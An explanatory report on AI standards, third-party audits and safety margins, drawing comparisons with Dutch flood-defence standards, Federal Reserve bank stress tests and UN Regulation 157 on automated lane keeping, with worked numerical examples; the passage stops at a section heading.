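# Standards and Third-Party Audits for AI Systems, and Safety Margins for Future Conditions

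## Standards, audits and safety margins explained

A standard is a published set of requirements for checking a product or an organisation. In a third-party audit, an independent outsider checks an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria, using information the public does not see. Governments and companies now use both to decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe enough to release or keep in service. Engineers in older fields also rely on a safety margin, the gap between the level of risk they estimate and the level they would refuse to accept. The margin allows for errors in the estimate and for later changes. Change matters a great deal with AI, because developers keep altering their systems and customers keep finding new uses for them after an audit.

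### Who writes standards, and how they come to bind

Many of the standards used in world trade come from two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies belong to both and work on the standards in technical committees, alongside other international organisations. European and national bodies can then adopt the standards. For example, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines the vocabulary for checking things against standards, is also a European and a Slovenian standard, with the same text.

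Government institutes also write standards and guidance. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, usually publishes a draft and invites comments. It did so in November 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability that a system gives its users. "SI" stands for superintelligence, the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use in place of "AI", though Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions remain unchanged for now. Trade associations and professional societies also run their own certification programmes, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer by Carnahan and Phelps (2018).

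Most of these texts are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a large buyer relies on them. Carnahan and Phelps give several American examples. The Federal Communications Commission requires radio transmitters to have a certificate, which is issued by private bodies that the Commission approves. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires workplace products to meet safety requirements and recognises private laboratories to check them. To be recognised, a laboratory must comply with two international ISO/IEC standards that would otherwise be voluntary.

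A law can also reward companies for following a standard without requiring them to. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, is an example (Bloomberg Law, *New AI Risk Guardrails for Companies Emerging With Texas Law*, 2026). A company taken to court by the state's attorney general may escape liability if it substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement that applies NIST's general framework to such systems, or with another recognised risk framework (DLA Piper, 2025). When NIST revises the profile, the requirements change for companies relying on it, without a vote in the Texas legislature. European law has a similar provision, the presumption of conformity, for companies that follow standards the EU has officially cited.

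### Measured results and processes

Carnahan and Phelps use a water pipe to show what a standard can specify. A performance standard, or outcome standard, sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, but leaves the material and manufacturing method to the maker. A design standard might instead require copper of a certain gauge and diameter, so a stainless steel pipe would fail however strong it was. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible, because design standards can hinder innovation. An inspector can determine whether a pipe meets either kind of standard by examining it.

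A process standard, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, applies to the organisation that makes the pipe. The company sets out its procedures for controlling quality, and a certifier audits whether they meet the standard and whether staff follow them. A company could ship some weak pipes and still pass the audit, as long as it logged the complaints and handled them according to its procedures.

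The main American standard for AI risk is of the process kind. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, after a request for information, three workshops and two drafts open to comment. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary, covers every sector and divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: the organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility, at every stage.
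- Map: it works out who will use a system, in what setting, and what could go wrong.
- Measure: it analyses those risks and keeps track of them.
- Manage: it decides which risks to deal with first, and deals with them.

Each organisation decides for itself how much risk is too much. NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Two companies with the same product could follow all four functions conscientiously and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a study of how other industries set limits on risk, observed that NIST recommends defining tolerances but offers little guidance on how to do it. NIST leaves this open partly because risk is hard to measure. It points out that many AI systems are opaque, and that a system which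 replaces human work needs a human baseline for comparison, which is hard to establish when the system does the work differently.

A process standard goes out of date slowly even where technology moves fast, because an instruction to identify and measure risks applies as well to next year's system as to this year's. However, an outsider can learn little from compliance alone about whether a given system is safe.

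NIST calls the framework a living document and is now revising it. Some of the revision is unrelated to changes in the technology. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST has also extended the framework without rewriting it. It published the generative AI profile in July 2024 and, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

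### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

Suppose a company sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A laboratory feeds it 10,000 old applications and counts how often it ranks a qualified person near the bottom. This is testing, which ISO/IEC defines as determining a characteristic of something according to a procedure. This produces a figure, which is not a certification by itself. AI developers call most of their tests evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Governments also run evaluations. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described a programme in which NIST uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas.

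An auditor of the ranking program would want not only the laboratory's figures but also the complaints file, the company's rules for changing the program, and evidence that staff obey those rules. The auditor would then judge how far all this meets requirements written before the audit began. Without such requirements, even a very thorough evaluation only provides material for an audit. Audits also vary in depth, and some proposals grade them by it.

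If an independent body then states that the program meets the requirements, it has certified the program. If the company issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps consider declarations suitable when a faulty product would do little harm, or when the authorities can punish the seller and remove the product from the market. An accreditation body examines the certifier itself and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent. An accredited certifier may still make a mistake about the ranking program.

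ISO/IEC defines a third party more strictly than everyday usage does. A third party must be independent of the product's provider and have no interest in the product as a user. An employer that tests a program before buying it is a second party, and so is a regulator acting for consumers. A consultant whom the seller hires and controls is doing first-party work, even if the report's cover suggests otherwise.

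In AI policy, people use these words much more loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying, because current proposals mix them. Some proposals would have outsiders audit a single use of AI, and others would have a government body approve systems before release. An assessment's scope matters more than its name. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center thinks lawmakers drew it too narrowly to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

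### Three ways to size a margin

Rules for airliners use all three of the usual methods, the simplest of which is a fixed factor. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires an airliner's structure to carry 1.5 times its limit load, the greatest load that designers expect in service. If the limit load on a part is 100 tonnes, the part has to hold 150. The wording dates from 1970 and was still in the Code in February 2026. The Code sets the same factor for large helicopters.

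The 100 tonnes comes from calculating loads under named scenarios. The American airliner rules, which Brazil's aviation regulator ANAC reproduces, specify manoeuvres and gusts for which designers must calculate the loads. Suppose, with invented figures, that the part carries 40 tonnes in level flight, 80 in the worst gust on the list and 100 in the sharpest manoeuvre. The designers build for 100, so the scenarios determine the 60-tonne margin above everyday conditions. Designers must also confirm their method by measuring loads in flight, unless they can show that it is reliable.

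The third method starts from a probability of failure. Koessler and colleagues cite the American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. A fleet that flew ten million hours a year at that rate would expect one such failure in a century. Designers add backup systems until the calculated chance falls below the limit. British nuclear regulation has two limits, which make the margin easier to see. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An operator who aims for the lower limit can underestimate the risk by a factor of 100 before reaching the upper one.

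The methods have different weaknesses. A fixed factor needs no forecast, but nobody can say exactly which surprises it covers. It has probably lasted so long in aviation because designers multiply it by a limit load that they recalculate for every new aircraft. It is clear what a scenario calculation covers, but it offers no reliable protection against events missing from the list. A probability lets people compare very different hazards, but they need failure records or models to calculate it.

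Such records are short for AI. Koessler and colleagues concluded in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They advised companies to state how much risk they would accept, use that limit to help choose capability thresholds (levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary), and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They also noted that a numerical limit on risk gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. But they argued that such a limit avoids locking in safeguards too early, because it sets the acceptable harm without prescribing how to stay within it. Capability thresholds are easier to check but need more upkeep, because someone has to keep reassessing whether a given ability still carries the risk it did when the company chose the threshold.

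### Fixed requirements and changing systems

A standard-setter fixes a requirement on one date, and a certifier checks a product against it on another. Suppose the ranking program is certified in January. In March the seller replaces its language model. In June the program gains a tool that searches the web for information about applicants, and by September some employers are using it to choose whom to dismiss. Perhaps nobody has broken the certified requirements, but the certifier never examined the program now in use. NIST's framework mentions a subtler problem: the data behind a system changes over time, sometimes unexpectedly, and this affects how far people can trust the system.

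Carnahan and Phelps point out that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord, and not its heating element, is not enough to give confidence that the pot is electrically safe. The example fits the web-search tool fairly well, although a web-search tool, unlike a heating element, can be added after the sale.

In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. ISO/IEC added both terms in the 2020 edition, which replaced one from 2004. In AI, sixteen years would span many generations of systems.

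The first of three possible answers is for regulators or developers to demand a larger margin now. If 5% is the highest acceptable wrongful rejection rate for the ranking program, they can require 2% at certification, which leaves room for the program to get worse. This works even when nobody notices the change, but only up to the size of the margin. A seller may also have to hold back a useful product to guard against a decline that never happens.

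They can recheck earlier. Carnahan and Phelps call such repeated checking surveillance. Certifiers of radio transmitters, for instance, must take samples from suppliers or the market and report the results to the Federal Communications Commission every year. For software, a change such as a new underlying model might be a better trigger for a recheck than a date. A recheck can catch the swap in March, but not the dismissals in September if the requirements cover only hiring.

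That requires someone to revise the rule faster. The Texas defence shows how a statute can incorporate a new version automatically. Faster revision leaves less time for consultation, though, and companies that built their compliance on the old text must start again. A revised rule also does nothing about programs already on the market until someone checks them against it.

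## Flood defences and bank stress tests, where margins come from scenarios

Dutch water authorities and the US Federal Reserve both base safety margins on conditions that have not yet occurred. Both recheck the results on a schedule, and officials in both countries have rewritten the rules within the past ten years. They face different problems, because the sea rises while a dike stays the same height, whereas a bank can rearrange its loans once it learns how the test works.

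### Flood risk as a legal number

About nine million people in the Netherlands live behind dikes and dunes on land that could flood, according to *Aren't the safety requirements in the Netherlands absurdly stringent*, a page from the Delta Programme, through which the government plans the country's flood protection. Dutch law states the required safety of these defences as a yearly probability of flooding.

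The Dutch flood standard starts from the risk to one person. Nobody behind a dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. PreventionWeb's *Implementing new safety norms in the Netherlands* calls this limit the local individual risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* reports that other fields use limits between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, so the Dutch figure lies in the middle of that range.

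Engineers then convert this risk into a flood probability for each stretch of dike. As an invented example, suppose nobody evacuates and a breach would kill one in 100 residents. A flood probability of 1 in 1,000 a year would give each resident a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. Where the water would rise faster and kill one in 20, the flood probability could be no higher than 1 in 5,000 a year to keep the same level of risk.

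That calculation gives only the base level. The Delta Programme's *What are the consequences of the new policy* explains that the government set stricter limits on flood probability where a flood could cause major economic damage or many casualties. The handbook on Dutch flood protection from ENW, a network of flood experts, covers cost-benefit analysis and societal risk (the chance of many deaths at once) as well as the basic level of protection.

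The law also uses two thresholds, a limit value and a stricter signal value. When a dike no longer meets the signal value, its manager must report this to the government. The gap between the two values leaves time to design, fund and build a reinforcement while the dike still meets the limit value.

### From a climate scenario to a dike

Water-level records are too short to show what happens once in 1,000 years, so engineers fit a statistical distribution to measured levels and river flows and extrapolate from it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this puts the once-in-1,000-years sea level at 5.0 metres today, and that a climate scenario adds 0.4 metres over the dike's planned lifetime of fifty years. The engineers then design the dike for 5.4 metres, with further allowances for waves and soil settling. They also check for seepage and sliding, which can destroy even a dike that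 is high enough.

For a river dike, the scenario describes rain and snow upstream. Engineers use it to raise their estimate of the flow expected once in 1,000 years, then use a hydraulic model to convert that flow into a water level at the dike. Either kind of dike is safer than the law requires when it opens, and the margin then shrinks every year.

If climate scientists later put the rise at 0.7 metres, the legal standard of 1 in 1,000 does not need to be amended, but the engineering requirement increases to 5.7 metres at the end of the dike's planned life. If the sea rises steadily, a dike built for 5.4 metres will fall short after about 29 years instead of fifty. The water authority has to discover this and strengthen the dike before then.

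Growth behind a dike is harder to accommodate. A flood does more harm when more people and wealth have moved in, and only a stricter probability in the legal standard can compensate. The older Dutch standards, 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper reaches of the rivers and 1 in 2,000 along the lower ones, no longer reflected the value of what different dikes protected. Yet in the mid-2000s the government was still planning 2.2 billion euros of river works to meet them. For the replacement standards, the Delta Programme considered scenarios for the climate and socio-economic development over the next fifty years. According to the programme, these standards took effect on 1 January 2017 and moved into the Environment Act in 2024.

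Water authorities test their dikes against the standards at fixed intervals. HHNK, the authority for the area north of Amsterdam, fully assesses its primary defences every twelve years and sends the assessment to the responsible minister, according to its *Assessing safety*. It also reports on their condition to a government inspectorate every year, and reinforces defences that fail the assessment.

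Reinforcing the defences takes time, though. In *Dutch flood protection policy and measures based on risk assessment*, Jorissen, Kraaij and Tromp (2016) expected about half of the primary defences to need work to meet the new standards. The national programme ranks the projects by actual flood risk and fits them into its budget. The Dutch government could tighten the standard at once, but people living behind many of the dikes had to wait for the protection.

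### How the Federal Reserve calculates a bank's buffer

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress required the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to test every year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. The Fed measures their strength by a capital ratio, which is roughly shareholders' equity divided by risk-weighted assets. For example, a corporate loan usually counts in full, most mortgages count at half their value, and US Treasury securities count as zero, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026). A bank with $100 billion of corporate loans and $10 billion of equity would have a ratio of 10%.

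Fed economists write a "severely adverse scenario" modelled on American recessions since the Second World War. They first choose a path for unemployment, then paths for output, house prices and other variables that fit it. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%. The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks against this scenario and stressed that its scenarios are not forecasts. Since 2019 the Fed has been able to choose a smaller rise in unemployment if the economy is already in a downturn. Banks with large trading businesses are also tested against a sudden market shock.

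The Fed then runs each bank's data through 21 models, described in its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Many use regression, which estimates from past data how, for example, loan losses change with unemployment. Together the models project the bank's capital ratio over nine quarters. The Fed assumes the bank's balance sheet stays the same size throughout, so no bank can pass by planning to stop lending.

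The lowest point in that projection determines the stress capital buffer, the extra capital that the bank must hold above the legal minimum:

Buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher.

All figures are percentages of risk-weighted assets. Citigroup's buffer from October 2025 was 3.6%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2025). A hypothetical bank could reach the same figure if its capital ratio fell from 13.0% at the start to 10.2% in the worst quarter, a drop of 2.8 points, and its planned dividends came to 0.8 points. If the ratio fell by only 1.2 points, the sum would be 2.0 and the bank would have to hold the 2.5% floor instead.

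Citigroup had to hold its 3.6% buffer on top of the 4.5% minimum that applies to every large bank, plus a 3.5% surcharge because its failure would endanger the world's financial system. The total was 11.6%, or $116 billion of equity for each $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. The scenario accounts for $36 billion of that.

For many banks, the scenario made no difference to the size of the buffer. Of the 31 banks on the Fed's list, 12 had the minimum buffer of 2.5%, among them JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. This minimum equals the fixed buffer that the Fed introduced after the crisis and kept when it added stress tests to the formula in 2020. At the other extreme, DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American holding company, had a buffer of 11.5%.

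The Levy Economics Institute criticises the Fed's scenario for omitting a recession in which interest rates stay high. Rates fall in the Fed's recession, as they would if weak demand pulled inflation down. But if an oil shock, for example, raised prices and unemployment together, the Fed might keep rates high. Borrowers would then default while the banks' fixed-rate assets were losing value. According to the Institute, the Fed's test counts the income that banks earn from high rates but only part of those losses. In 2024 the Fed projected that the banks' overall capital ratio would drop by as much as 2.8 points, but two years later it projected a drop of only 1.6. The Institute attributes the change to higher projected revenue, not lower losses, which would mean that the margin shrank without a reduction in the danger it should cover.

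### Two years of changes to the test

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would make the test more open and its results less volatile. Groups representing large banks sued the same month, complaining that opaque models were producing volatile results (Hintze, 2026).

The first proposal, the Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, followed in April 2025. It would base each buffer on the average of two years' projected declines. Governor Adriana Kugler voted for it but worried about relying on outdated information, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. If a bank took on more risk and its projected decline rose from 2 points to 4, the Fed would count 3 points in the first year and the full 4 only in the second. The Levy Economics Institute adds that averaging makes requirements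 slightly stricter while projected declines are shrinking, as they have been, and will slow the rise in requirements once projected declines start to grow.

In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its full models, including their equations and coefficients, and inviting comments on the scenarios every year. It froze the existing buffers until 2027 while it considered the responses, so the results of the 2026 test did not change any bank's requirement. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the banks' combined capital fell by the least since 2020 in that test. Eight banks had skipped the 2025 test, as the rules generally allow smaller participants to do in odd-numbered years, so the freeze left them with buffers based on the 2024 test.

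The Fed adopted the changes to its stress tests on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The fullest account of the final rules comes from a Chinese financial news site (鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Fed will ask for comments on the scenarios and on major model changes every year. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks instead of one, and the larger loss will count. The Fed will start averaging results in 2028, so that the average includes only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on. It expects year-to-year swings in capital requirements to fall by about half and their overall level to stay roughly the same.

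### Should banks know the test in advance?

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defends disclosure as a matter of due process. A capital requirement binds a bank as a rule does, and in her view the Fed should not set one in a way that is "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny" (RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025)). According to a statement in support of the proposals, published by the Federal Reserve (2025), outside comments would also help the Fed improve its models and scenarios. Banks also want to be able to plan, because they are less likely to face a sudden demand for capital if they can work out how a new line of business will affect their buffer.

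Opponents object to that same ability. Suppose the Fed's published equations project lower losses on car loans than on credit card debt, even though the car loans are just as risky. A bank that shifted its lending from credit cards to car loans would then need a smaller buffer without having reduced its risk. If every large bank did so, all of them would be exposed to the same error in the equations. Michael Barr (2025), the Fed governor who later cast the only vote against the final rules, predicted that banks would game the tests in this way and called the result "illusory comfort".

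The calendar in the 2025 proposal offers some protection against banks adjusting to the scenarios. The Fed would have tested balance sheets as they stood on 30 September and published the proposed scenarios by 15 October, the deadline given in Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency*. By the time a bank saw the scenarios, it would have been too late to adjust its loan book. The protection is weaker for trading positions, which the Fed records on a separate date that can fall after publication. The calendar does little to stop banks from adjusting to the models, because a bank that studies this year's equations can use most of what it learns next year.

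Barr also objects that consultation slows the Fed down. He treated the freeze as proof, writing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that the tests were already stagnating, with buffers stuck at "outdated levels". The freeze does show that consultation can delay a reset by more than a year. But the delay may have been a one-off, since the Fed was putting all its models out for comment at once and will later consult only on major changes.

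There is less evidence that disclosure lowers capital requirements. The Fed calculated that the model changes it proposed alongside disclosure would have raised banks' capital ratios under stress by an average of 0.29 points over the previous two years (*DFAST model changes would boost capital ratios*), which would mean smaller buffers for banks above the floor. PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026) notes that the Fed also made some commodity shocks, including the one for oil, milder in the final 2026 scenarios than in the draft. Both changes go in the direction Barr predicted, but neither shows banks gaming the test. The mild results of June 2026 do not show it either, because the Fed kept its models largely unchanged that year (Federal Reserve, 2026). His prediction will be easier to test once banks have had several years to study the published equations.

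鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the stress test to set capital requirements and instead use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. The Fed could then vary the scenarios freely and keep them secret, since no bank's legal obligations would depend on them. But it would lose the only part of the capital requirement based on its own projections of each bank's losses.

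### Who chooses, who checks and how often

| | Dutch flood defences | American bank buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scenario | Government climate scientists and planners | The Fed, after public comment |
| Who does the calculation | The water authority that manages the dike | The Fed, using data from the bank |
| Who checks it | The minister and a national inspectorate | The bank, which can ask for reconsideration, and outsiders who comment on the models |
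| How often the number is reset | Assessment every twelve years; the legal probability changes only by legislation | Normally every year; frozen in 2026; a two-year average from 2028 |

A water authority that assesses its own dikes is doing first-party work in ISO/IEC's terms, so the system relies on the inspectorate and the report to the minister. The Fed does the calculation itself, which prevents a bank from choosing favourable assumptions. But a mistake in one of the Fed's models affects every bank it tests, and until recently outsiders had too little information to find one. Banks can contest their results, as Morgan Stanley did in 2025. The Fed published the bank's final buffer, 4.3%, a month after most of the others.

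The intervals between assessments suit how quickly conditions change. Average sea level rises by millimetres a year, so sea-level rise alone is unlikely to make a dike that passes one assessment dangerous before the next. A bank can transform its trading book within weeks, so even a yearly test may miss the change. Developers can replace the model inside an AI product just as quickly.

### What the method needs, and what AI regulators have

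Dutch engineers and Fed economists can turn a scenario into a number because hydraulic models convert river flow into water levels and the Fed's equations convert unemployment into loan losses. AI regulators have something comparable for a few narrow products, such as automated cars, whose makers can simulate traffic scenarios, but not for general-purpose AI. Forecasts of AI progress project what systems will be able to do, but no accepted method converts an ability into an expected amount of harm, so Koessler and colleagues' warning about unreliable risk estimates applies.

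The models in turn depend on records. Dutch engineers have long series of measured water levels, and the Fed has data on many recessions. Even so, the Levy Economics Institute identified a plausible kind of recession that the Fed's scenario excludes. The records for AI cover only a few years, and many describe systems that their developers have since replaced. Regulators can build longer records by requiring companies to report incidents, but that takes time.

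How much risk to accept is a political decision, and AI regulators could make it without better science. The Dutch set an explicit tolerance for flood risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. The Fed decides how severe a recession banks should withstand without saying how likely that recession is. NIST, by contrast, lets each organisation decide how much AI risk it will bear.

Publication also matters more for AI than for dikes, because an AI developer, like a bank, can prepare for a test it knows, while publishing a dike's design doesn't make a storm surge worse. NIST grades AI models on exclusive data, which makes such preparation harder but gives up some of the openness that Bowman wants for banks.

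The 2.5% floor is the part of the bank formula that AI regulators could copy most easily, because it needs no forecast. They would still have to choose a scale for it. Dutch engineers measure a dike's spare height in metres, and the Fed measures a buffer in percentage points of capital, but regulators have no agreed unit for how far an AI system is from being dangerous.

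## Automated driving, where safety rules are written as traffic scenarios

Regulators can measure some of the dangers of automated driving in terms of distance and time. For example, when another car pulls in front of an automated one, the gap and the closing speed largely determine whether they collide. Writers of vehicle standards therefore describe traffic situations, calculate what a careful human driver could do in each, and require the automated system to do at least as well.

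### The conditions in which a car may drive itself

Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its maker intends it to drive without help. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, includes weather, geography, time of day, traffic and speed among these conditions. It was issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules also apply in many countries outside Europe. A maker might declare a domain of dry motorways in daylight at up to 90 km/h. When the car is about to leave that domain, the system must ask the driver to take over, and if nobody responds, it must stop the car safely.

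A maker who doubts the system's performance in heavy rain can exclude heavy rain, so narrowing the domain is the easiest way to add a safety margin. But conditions also interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates the list of conditions and their permitted ranges from the relations between them, such as how a car's tightest turn depends on its speed. Engineers can often state the ranges easily, but they find many of the relations, especially those involving weather, almost impossible to define in advance. The description of the domain is therefore often incomplete.

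Christensen and colleagues propose defining the domain from recorded data instead. Their method treats recorded conditions and those close to them as inside the domain, and conditions far from any record as outside. If the records include rain and low sun but never both at once, that combination may stay outside the domain until someone collects the data. They tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation case, not on cars.

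### Known and unknown hazards

A car can get into danger although none of its parts has failed. Its camera may work perfectly and still miss a pale trailer against a bright sky. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards of this kind, while the older ISO 26262 deals with faults. As Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain, ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

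| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers have examined the scenario, and the car copes | Engineers know that the car can fail here |
| Unknown | Nobody has examined the scenario, but the car would cope | Nobody has examined the scenario, and the car would fail |

For known hazards, engineers find the limit beyond which the car can't drive safely, then improve the system or exclude those conditions from the car's operating domain. They must also search for unknown hazards, for instance by varying conditions at random in a simulator. The standard does not require them to find every hazard, but they must show that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level. Hodge and colleagues mention a common rule, which is to stop when reducing the risk further would cost far more than it is worth.

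Engineers write each scenario at three levels of detail. They begin with a description in words, such as "a car cuts in on a motorway". They then set ranges, perhaps gaps of 5 to 50 metres and closing speeds of up to 60 km/h. Finally, they pick a single value from each range so that a simulator can run the scenario.

ISO 34502 sets out how to evaluate a driving system with such scenarios. Engineers consider what can go wrong with the car's perception, the behaviour of other road users and the car's motion, and derive critical scenarios from each. Japanese carmakers use a similar approach in JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*, which includes separate checks of how well its scenarios cover encounters with other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The framework also draws on records from a Japanese institute for accident research, which are a good source of situations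 in which people crash but may lack those that are difficult only for a computer.

Developers still have to draw a conclusion about the whole car from the test results. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes for the developer to address, but sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires measurements in service that would reveal when a claim in the argument has stopped being true. For example, if the argument relies on the car recognising traffic cones, the developer should count the cones the car misses on real roads.

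### A cut-in, step by step

UN Regulation 157 describes three critical scenarios. In a cut-in, another car suddenly moves into the lane ahead. In a cut-out, the car ahead suddenly leaves the lane, which may expose a stationary vehicle. In the third, the car ahead brakes hard. Under the regulation, a collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" would have avoided it.

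It offers two models of this driver. The first has fixed delays and can only brake:

- The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, starting when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
- Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
- Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full strength of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

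Suppose an automated car is travelling at 54 km/h (15 metres per second) in heavy traffic. A car in the next lane, doing 36 km/h (10 metres per second), starts to pull in 9 metres ahead. The gap closes at 5 metres per second until the automated car starts to brake.

| Step | Duration | Gap closes by | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver judges the risk | 0.40 s | 2.00 m | 7.00 m |
| The driver reacts | 0.75 s | 3.75 m | 3.25 m |
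| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.54 m | 0.71 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.36 s | 0.49 m | 0.22 m |

The third row assumes that braking builds up at a steady rate over 0.6 seconds. Without braking, the gap would close by 3 metres in that time. Braking reduces this by 7.6 × 0.6² ÷ 6, or 0.46 metres, and cuts the closing speed to 2.72 metres per second. Full braking then brings the closing speed to zero while the gap closes by another 2.72² ÷ (2 × 7.6), or 0.49 metres.

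The simulated driver avoids the other car by 22 centimetres, so a collision would count as preventable. If the other car had pulled in at 8 metres, the driver would have hit it while the braking was still building up, and the collision would count as unpreventable. At these speeds, the threshold is a gap of about 8.8 metres. The regulation allows stronger braking of 0.85 g once the two cars fully overlap, which would change the threshold by less than 20 centimetres.

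The second model represents a driver who anticipates trouble. This driver brakes gently, at up to 4 metres per second squared, when the gap first looks too short, and at up to 6 if the situation becomes critical.

Both models are guidance. For cut-ins, the regulation also contains a binding formula. The system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, in seconds, exceeds

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

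with the closing speed in metres per second. The 6 is a braking rate, and 0.35 seconds is the allowance for everything that happens before braking takes effect. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second the limit is 0.77 seconds, or 3.8 metres. The measurement comes later than in the driver model, when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking.

The formula can require more than the simulated driver could do. In the earlier example of a cut-in at 8 metres, if the other car takes 0.8 seconds to move from its first noticeable drift to that point over the marking, the gap shrinks to 4 metres and the time to collision is 0.8 seconds. This is just above the limit, so the automated system must avoid a collision that the simulated driver could not. UNECE expects automated systems to manage this sometimes, since they can react faster than people.

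The formula applies only if the other car keeps its speed constant and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. It therefore does not cover a driver who pulls in and immediately brakes hard, although the system must still try to reduce the danger. The general duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions still applies, but there is no equally simple number for checking compliance with it.

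### Allowing for wear, speeding and higher limits

Some of the regulation's requirements build in a margin for later conditions. A maker must declare the detection range of the car's sensors, and the definition of that range accounts for their deterioration over the vehicle's lifetime. If a sensor detects cars at 60 metres when new but only 50 when worn, the maker should declare 50. The maker must also notify the approval authority of changes to the sensors, which then undergo another assessment.

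The rules for lane changes include a margin for other drivers' speeding. When the system detects no vehicle approaching in the lane it wants to enter, it must assume that one is just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit (or at 160 km/h, if that is lower). The lane change must not force the assumed vehicle to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared or bring it closer than the distance the automated car covers in a second. If the speed limit is 120 km/h and the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h, its sensors must reach about 65 metres behind it before it can change lanes, even if it has monitored the lane long enough to use the shortest reaction time in the rules.

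The regulation has changed quickly. The first version, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), took effect on 22 January 2021 and limited systems to 60 km/h. An amended version followed on 4 January 2023 and raised the limit to 130 km/h. To exceed 60 km/h, a system must be able to change lanes by itself when it makes an emergency stop after the driver fails to respond.

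The amendment permitted faster driving without extending the same pedestrian protection to the higher speeds. Under the first version, at any speed at which the system could operate, it had to avoid hitting a pedestrian who was crossing in plain view. The amended version requires this only up to 60 km/h, and above that the system must use strategies that reduce the chance of a collision. The requirement differs because cars take much longer distances to stop at higher speeds. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 109 metres from 130 km/h. Pedestrians are not allowed on these roads, so the case should be rare.

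### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

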